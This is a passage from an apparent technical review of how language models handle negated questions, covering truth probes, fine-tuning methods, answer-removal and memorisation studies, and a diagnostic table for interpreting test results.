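| Original question | 10 | 6 |
| Negated question | 9 | 8 |
| Training target (*β* = 2.67) | 7.3 | 11.3 |

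The negation lowers Madrid's score by 1 and raises Paris's by 2, too little to change the answer. Multiplying both changes by 2.67 puts Paris 4 points ahead, matching Madrid's original lead. If Madrid had started 8 points ahead, the multiplier *β* would have to be 5.33, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction. Training moves the model towards the target scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

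The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, where its answer-change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The next table gives results for the five sources they did not train on. Variety is the share of answers outside the most common category.

| Training method | Answers that changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
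| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |

Only ALiT, among the methods in the table, greatly increased the number of changed answers without producing many of the wrong kind or relying on a stock answer. It barely affected accuracy on the original questions, and the model's average on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

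Even with ALiT, the model changed its answer less often when the habitual alternative matched the original answer. ALiT raised the answer-change rate from 34.2% to only 40.2% in those cases, and from 53.2% to 67.1% when the two differed. Both final rates are well below ALiT's overall rates, which is impossible if the overall rates are averages over the same cases. Either the researchers weighted or selected the cases differently, or one set of figures is wrong.

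### What remains of the claim that models ignore "not"

Negation changes these models' internal numbers even when they repeat an answer, so they do not literally ignore it. The earlier formula for the share of negations a model ignores is better read as an estimate of how often negation failed to change the answer. The result is equally wrong for a user either way, but the difference matters to someone trying to fix the model, because strengthening an existing response to negation may be easier than creating one.

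The evidence covers only small and medium-sized open models. Yoon and colleagues could not look inside GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. They worked out the mechanism from cases where a model handled negation correctly, and their detailed study of failures uses only two sets of factual questions. All their questions were open-ended, and models may process yes/no questions differently because suppressing "yes" leaves only one alternative.

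### Reading truth from a model's internal state

Researchers also test whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, whatever it answers. They give the model statements labelled true or false, record its internal activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those activations. Negated statements are a hard test for a probe for the same reason that negated questions are a hard test for a model. A probe that has learned to detect familiar pairings, such as Paris with France, will correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true but will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

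Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned negation into a training method that needs no labels. They attach the answer "yes" to each question, then the answer "no", and have a probe give each version a probability of being true. Since exactly one version is true, the two probabilities should add up to 1. The probe learns by minimising

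(*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises inconsistency. The second stops the probe from giving every version a probability of 0.5, which would be consistent but useless.

Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any bias towards one answer. The probes also remained accurate when a prompt began with wrongly answered questions. Such prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe scored 83.8%.

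Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) object in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that consistency is not enough to identify truth. A probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it satisfies the formula perfectly, regardless of whether the statements are true. It resembles the model that answers no whenever a question contains "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average, so that the "yes" and "no" versions no longer formed separate clusters.

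The precaution failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each group were true, and its accuracy was 55%. Better normalisation might fix this fault, but other properties would also pass the consistency test. For example, "true and widely believed" would pass because the probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it always add up to 1.

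Probes trained with labels also failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements about several subjects. The probes were right about 81 to 83% of the time on new statements about scientific facts but only 37 to 41% on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated statements rose to only 53 to 60% when the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

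In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that a model's internal numbers separate true from false along one direction for affirmative statements and along another for negated ones. Both directions combine a general truth signal with a second signal that reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two signals, so it goes wrong on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement separates the signals, and the resulting probe classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

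The second signal may be only a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Between layers 4 and 10, these probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, they ranked negated statements well. The two signals were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general truth signal dominated from layer 16.

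The choice of layer also complicates a comparison between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the model rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently across negation, but beating chance is a weak test, and Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals still mixed.

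An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an investor who makes good forecasts by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. A probe might correctly classify "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false in a model that still answers "Madrid" to the negated question. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as activation patching.

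## Ruling out other explanations for a failure or a pass

Most testers can't look inside the model, but they can rule out many explanations by asking a few more questions about the same subject. The table collects the earlier examples about amoxicillin and metformin (the diabetes drug). Only the fifth question is new.

| Question | Correct answer | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it true that amoxicillin can treat strep throat? | Yes | Original question |
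| Is it true that amoxicillin cannot treat strep throat? | No | Negated variant |
| Is it true that metformin can treat strep throat? | No | Exposes a habit of saying yes |
| Is it true that metformin cannot treat strep throat? | Yes | Exposes a habit of saying no whenever "not" appears |
| Is it true that the bacteria that cause strep throat are resistant to amoxicillin? | No | Asks for much the same fact without a negation |
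| Is it true that amoxicillin can often treat strep throat? | Yes | Adds a harmless word |

### Five other reasons for a failure

A model with a yes-bias gets the first question right and the second wrong, just like a model that missed the "not". The third question distinguishes them, because the biased model says yes to that too. This is one reason to balance the answer key. People may have a similar bias. Rush, Rankin and White (2016) note in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* that students who guess choose "true" more often than "false". In the veterinary exams they studied, students got 95.2% of the true statements right and 92.3% of the false ones, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

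A model may also have learned the fact and have trouble only with the negative wording. The fifth question tests for this by putting nearly the same content in the affirmative. If the model answers that amoxicillin "cannot treat" strep throat but also that the bacteria are not resistant to it, the wording is more likely to be the problem. For a multiple-choice question such as "Which is NOT an antibiotic: amoxicillin, azithromycin, doxycycline or ibuprofen?", the tester can keep the options and ask which one is a painkiller. The answer is still ibuprofen. This version may be easier for another reason, though. "Ibuprofen" and "painkiller" often occur together, so a model could answer by association.

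The item itself may be ambiguous even after an expert has checked it. The best further check is to have several knowledgeable people answer it under the same instructions as the model. Each person should answer only one question from each pair, so that the contrast doesn't draw attention to the "not". If people disagree, the tester should drop the item. If they agree on an answer that isn't in the key, the key is probably wrong. The tester should make these decisions before seeing the model's answers, to avoid being tempted to drop the items that the model failed.

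A model may also fail because it misreads the instructions. GPT-4o, for example, did badly on one kind of X-ray question until Fang and colleagues explained how to treat negated options. The wording of an answer option can matter too. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, the researchers replaced the correct option with one of four phrases meaning that no option was right. Llama 8B chose "None of the above" 32% of the time but "Answer not found" only 13% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 48% and 38%. A tester should therefore write several prompts in advance and report the results for each, because reporting only the best or worst result would be misleading.

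Finally, the model may have failed because it couldn't reason before answering. Running the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off tests this. In the ethical-question audits, reasoning cut one model's inconsistency by more than half but helped others much less. A model that fails only with reasoning off can handle the negation, but it doesn't do so reliably in an immediate answer, which is still a serious fault in a product that answers immediately.

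### People also have trouble with negative wording

Exam boards have long treated negative questions as a problem. The NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells question writers to "avoid negative and true/false phrasing" in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020). The Korean medical licensing exam prohibits questions such as "Which of the following is NOT correct?" According to Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations*, the reason is that negative wording makes questions harder for people to understand and increases their errors.

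The evidence from exams is less clear. Rush and colleagues examined 1,925 questions that 50 teachers had written for third-year veterinary students. They classed negative wording as a flaw and found it in 198 of the multiple-choice questions, about 12%. But in their statistical models, it didn't predict how many students got a question right or how well the question separated strong students from weak ones. The students averaged seven years of higher education, and Rush and colleagues had expected such experienced test-takers to cope better with flawed questions. The negative questions may also have covered easier material. The study didn't test affirmative versions of the same questions, so it can't isolate the effect of the negative wording.

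In CondaQA, people were also less consistent when an edit changed what was negated in the passage than when it only reworded the passage, but their consistency dropped much less than the models' did.

Rules for writing good exams don't always suit tests of language models. NCCPA also discourages true/false questions, but these questions have the clearest answer keys for a negated-question test. Kim and colleagues recommend changing "Which of the following is NOT an appropriate next step?" to "What is the best next step?" The new question is better for an exam, but it has a different correct answer, so it can't serve as an affirmative control for the original.

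### Does the test measure reading or knowledge?

One objection to the test is that if exam boards avoid negative questions because such questions confuse people who know the material, a model's errors on them may reflect poor reading rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

The objection is right that a failure doesn't prove a model lacks medical knowledge. A model that knows which drugs treat strep throat but misreads "cannot" has a reading problem. But a medical model needs to read negations correctly. Patient records contain phrases such as "no known allergies" and "denies chest pain", and prescribing rules list patients who should not receive a drug. Exam writers accept this point. Rush and colleagues make an exception for questions about contraindicated treatments (those that would be unsafe for the patient) and advise printing "CONTRAINDICATED" in bold, underlined capitals, emphasis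 that a patient's notes rarely provide.

This reply justifies testing the kinds of negation that doctors encounter. It is a much weaker justification for testing questions like "Which is not the best treatment?", which hardly anyone asks in a clinic. To find out whether a model is safe to use with patient records, testers should take the negations from such records and report the result separately from the model's score for medical knowledge.

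### A pass that came from a cue in the training data

The clearest example of a misleading pass comes from Sen and Saffari, who trained five copies of BERT, each on a different set of reading questions. For each question, the model either copies an answer from a passage or replies that the passage doesn't contain one. Sen and Saffari then negated the test questions with "n't" or "never" and, in a separate test, added a filler word such as "really".

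The table shows F1 scores, which measure how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the answer key, on a scale from 0 to 100. The key for the negated questions still contains the original answers, so a lower score is better on those questions.

| Training and test set | Original questions | With a filler word | Negated | Share of original score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
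| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 2.0 | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 42.0 | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 94% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 16.1 | 48% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 87% |

Four of the models kept 48 to 94% of their original score, while the SQuAD model kept under 3%. Judged by this test alone, the SQuAD model understands negation and the others mostly don't. The filler words also show that the SQuAD model didn't drop its answer just because a word was added.

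Sen and Saffari then counted how often a training question with "n't" or "never" had no answer in its passage.

| Training set | Questions with "n't" that had no answer | Questions with "never" that had no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 14% | 6% |

Paid workers wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions to look as if the passage answered them, and adding "n't" or "never" to an ordinary question is an easy way to do that. A model trained on these questions can learn that such words usually mean "no answer". It would then drop its original answer nearly every time a question is negated, without working out what the negated question means.

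Sen and Saffari infer this from the training data and don't report the SQuAD model's answers to the negated questions. A direct test would use negated questions that can be answered from the passage. For example, if a passage says that one of two explorers never came home, the answer to "Who never came home?" is that explorer's name. A model that relies on the cue would predict that the question has no answer.

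The SQuAD model's score of 2.0 on negated questions presumably leaves out the unanswerable ones. When Sen and Saffari deleted the questions entirely, the model still scored 49.5, mainly because it did well on the unanswerable ones. A model that called every negated question unanswerable should do about as well, because the unanswerable questions are still scored against "no answer". If the scores for the other four models also leave these questions out, the right baselines for those models are lower, and they kept 79 to 98% of their score instead of 48 to 94%. Either way, they kept much more of their score than the SQuAD model did.

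The other four results also have an alternative explanation. The Natural Questions model scored about the same with a negation as with a filler word, and it scored 50.3 when it saw only the first word of each question. A model that scores that high from "Who" or "When" alone is barely using the rest of the question, so its failure may have little to do with negation in particular. A tester can check for this by deleting most of the question and counting how many answers stay the same.

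### Training on the test or its format

A model can also pass because its training included published negation tests. NeQA and CondaQA have been public for years, and a developer who wants to fix a known weakness has good reason to train on them or similar tests. The model may then have memorised the items or learned a shortcut that works only in that format, such as avoiding every option that begins with "No".

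*None of the Above, Less of the Right* shows how to detect such a habit with a training experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on general exam questions in which "None of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and compared it with a copy trained only on ordinary questions.

| Training | Ordinary questions | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
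| Ordinary questions only | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the new format | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation on the new format | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

The doubling in the middle column overstates how much training improved the model's ability to reject wrong options. Accuracy in the last column fell by about nine points, so part of the gain came from choosing "None of the above" more readily. The same thing happened on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the researchers had not used for training. With direct preference optimisation, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when "None of the above" was right and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong.

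A negated-question test should include questions where the negation changes the answer and questions where it doesn't, such as those with a "not" in an irrelevant background sentence. Newly written questions make it less likely that a model passes by recognizing them from its training data. Adding a second format, such as open questions after multiple choice, guards against a habit that works only in the first format.

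### Removing the correct answer

Some researchers test for surface pattern matching without negating the question. In an answer-removal test, they replace the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that recalled the wording of the original answer can no longer find it among the options. To choose the new option with confidence, the model has to reject all the others.

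Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, gave this test to 16 models, using the public exam benchmark MMLU and a private set of university entrance questions in Spanish, each with a professional translation. The models lost an average of 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private set. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, were the most robust. On the English MMLU questions, DeepSeek fell from 72% to 60% and o3-mini from 89% to 65%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%.

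Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported the medical version, the study The Decoder described, in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave six models both forms of the 68 MedQA questions that had passed the clinician's check, with a prompt to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Correct option removed | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
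| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table, where the counts of correct answers add up. The article's text assigns the drops for the three middle models differently. The printed confidence intervals are less reliable than the counts, because their endpoints are all whole multiples of 1/74, as if they were calculated from 74 questions instead of 68.

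Bedi and colleagues report a significant decline for every model, but DeepSeek-R1's net loss was only six questions. Under the exact McNemar test, that loss is significant at the 5% level only if no question went from wrong to right. The drops for the last four models are large enough that their significance doesn't depend on this.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right*, the largest of the three studies, tested 28 models on MMLU. The next table compares the average accuracy of each study's models.

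| Study and questions | Original | Correct option removed | Who checked that the new option was right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, English MMLU | 66% | 30% | Nobody; a script removed questions with incompatible options |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, private set in Spanish | 69% | 38% | Nobody; same script |
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | 89% | 63% | A clinician |
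| *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, MMLU | 74% | 35% | GPT-4o, with people checking a sample |

#### What else could cause the drop

All three studies found large losses, but several faults unrelated to memorisation could have contributed.

Models may avoid the new option, "none of the others", because it is common in exams but seldom correct, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it on only 9% of the English MMLU questions. A model that had only lost its remembered answer and was guessing at random would have chosen it far more often, and so scored higher.

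*None of the Above, Less of the Right* includes a control in which "None of the above" replaces one of the wrong options. Average accuracy fell only from 74% to 67%, which shows that the presence of the phrase alone did little harm. The control doesn't rule out the possibility that models avoid choosing the phrase. A model that never chooses it would still do well on the control, since it has one fewer option to consider, but would fail every question where "None of the above" is the right answer.

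The new question also requires more knowledge. A model can answer the original by ranking one option above the rest, but after the change it has to reject every remaining option. If it rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, it rejects all three only 73% of the time. Its failures would then reflect gaps in its knowledge, not necessarily memorisation.

Some items, like the earlier question about cannula sizes, have no good answer after the change. Only about half of the social science questions and 73% of the science and mathematics questions were suitable for the test by the standard in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept 95% of MMLU, so their test probably includes many unsuitable items. Bedi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a clinician, but this left them with a small sample.

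The subjects with the largest drops in accuracy fit these explanations. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it is not among the options, whereas the correct answer to an ethics question is often the best of several defensible ones.

People also do worse when "None of the above" is the right answer. The same paper cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. That drop of about 20 points is roughly half the average drop for the 28 models, though the exams were different. Neither Bedi nor Sánchez Salido tested people on their altered questions, so we can't tell how much of the loss is specific to language models. The Korean licensing exam prohibits both "none of the above"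 and negative questions.

Asking models to write out their reasoning didn't prevent the losses. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not ask for this, which may have put the ordinary models at a disadvantage. But Bedi and colleagues did, and GPT-4o still lost 37 points.

### How much memorisation can explain

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of memorisation, partly because it was larger on the public questions than on the private ones. But the difference is only about seven percentage points, and models lost half their score on questions that had never been public, so most of the drop must have another cause.

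They also report that models' scores fell more on the original-language questions than on the translations, which a model is less likely to have seen, but their averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. On MMLU, the loss was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private set, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to support a conclusion either way.

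Nananukul and Kejriwal got more direct evidence by having models reconstruct medical questions from the answer options. They ran this analysis on 12 models in September 2026. Of all the questions in the set, each model answered 56 to 71% correctly but could not reconstruct them, and it both correctly answered and reconstructed only 7 to 25%.

Accuracy was 7.4 points lower on the questions that models couldn't reconstruct than on the others, but since overall accuracy averaged 82.3%, it must still have been about 81% on those questions. When the researchers withheld the answer options and asked for a written answer, the gap grew to 14.5 points, so familiarity may help more when a model has no options to choose from. Easier questions could also be easier to reconstruct, which would produce a gap without any memorisation.

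Another comparison is evidence against memorisation. For each company's pair of models, Nananukul and Kejriwal picked out the questions that only the larger model answered correctly. The larger model reconstructed these questions less often than questions overall, by 6.5 points on average. If larger models did better mainly because they remembered more of the exam, they should have reconstructed these questions more often.

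A model that fails to reconstruct a question may still have seen it in training and learned from it which answer goes with a set of symptoms. Even so, these results make it unlikely that memorized questions account for most of the correct answers.

These results don't contradict the answer-removal studies, because a model can depend on the options without having memorised the questions. Withholding the options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. That drop is as large as many in the answer-removal tests, even though there was no unpopular "none" option for models to avoid. Written answers are harder for other reasons too, but recognising a good option evidently takes less knowledge than producing the answer or rejecting every alternative.

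#### Two other checks for memorisation

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found stronger signs of memorisation in MMLU. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and found substantial overlap, along with the correct answer, for 13.8% of them. For each of another 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an indirect version that described the key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy for six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The researchers don't report checking that the rewrites kept the same answers, so faulty rewrites may account for some of the seven-point drop.

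Reddy M and Karmakar report that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation. To test for it, they hid either a wrong option or one word of the question and asked the model to fill the gap. Models are trained to infer words from context, so they can often guess a missing word, which Reddy M and Karmakar treat as almost impossible. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the ordinary questions, barely above chance, and never filled in a hidden word correctly. This looks like a technical fault, because a program that failed to extract the model's final answers would explain it more simply than the unusual kind of memorisation they propose.

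Rewording the questions without changing their meaning is a useful control for a negated-question test. If accuracy falls by seven points after this rewording, a seven-point drop after adding "not" is no evidence of a special problem with negation.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports that the models were about as accurate on new questions written by experts as on published ones. This is further evidence against memorisation as the main source of high scores, although all the models scored close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Models from different companies also made the same errors on the hardest questions. They may have learned the same mistaken associations from similar training data, a fault that new questions alone can't reveal.

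### Do better models become robust without special effort?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become reliable as they master a subject, so separate tests of robustness might soon be unnecessary. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, asking each question in 24 set-ups that varied features such as the wording, the solved examples and the temperature. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

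Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models label as positive or negative, accuracy was 95 to 97% and consistency was 81 to 94%. The researchers conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis, because robustness is likely to improve along with performance.

Part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right has few chances to give inconsistent answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that models were far more consistent than they would be if errors fell at random, but this may mostly show that some questions are harder than others. If every attempt were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would answer a question correctly 24 times in a row only 38% of the time. If it always missed the same 4% of questions, it would answer the other 96% correctly all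 24 times.

Performance also didn't fully explain consistency. On the yes/no reading questions in BoolQ, two OpenAI models differed by one point in performance, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%.

The argument has a more basic limit for negated questions. As the researchers acknowledge, it covers only changes that preserve the meaning, and negation changes it. A model that answers "Madrid" to every question containing "capital" and "Spain" is consistent across paraphrases, but it also answers "Madrid" when the question contains "not". If a model ignores negation, learning more facts lowers its score on the negated variants, as happened with the older models tested on NeQA.

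Answer removal also changes which option is correct, and there the link with performance is weaker. In the results from Sánchez Salido and colleagues, models with higher original scores tended to lose a smaller share of them, with correlations from −0.47 to −0.78. Original performance therefore explained between 22 and 61% of the variation in losses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started 14 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-70B on the English MMLU questions and finished 20 points behind it. Even a model that scores high on the original questions therefore needs to be tested on the negated ones.

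### What different patterns of results support

The table assumes that the model usually answers the original questions correctly.

| Pattern | Best-supported explanation |
| --- | --- |
| It repeats its original answers to the negated questions, in several prompts and with reasoning on, but answers affirmative versions of the same content correctly | The negation doesn't affect its answers enough |
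| It also says yes to false claims that contain no negation | Yes-bias |
| It gets both the negated question and the affirmative version of the same content wrong | It may not know the fact, even if it got the original right |
| Knowledgeable people disagree with one another or with the answer key | The item is ambiguous or the key is wrong |
| It fails with one prompt and passes with others | It misread the instructions |
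| It fails when it answers immediately and passes when it reasons first | It can handle the negation, but not reliably in immediate answers |
| A harmless extra word or a paraphrase lowers its score as much as the negation does | General sensitivity to wording |
| It gives much the same answers when most of the question is missing | It barely uses the question |
| It drops its original answers, but also says "no" or "no answer" when a negated question has a different correct answer | It treats the negative word as a cue |
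| It passes published negation tests and fails newly written ones of similar difficulty | Training on the published items or their format |
| It rejects each wrong option when asked about them separately, but won't choose "none of the other answers" | Avoidance of that option |
| It passes new, balanced items in several formats, including some where the negation leaves the answer unchanged | It uses the negation correctly in questions of these kinds |
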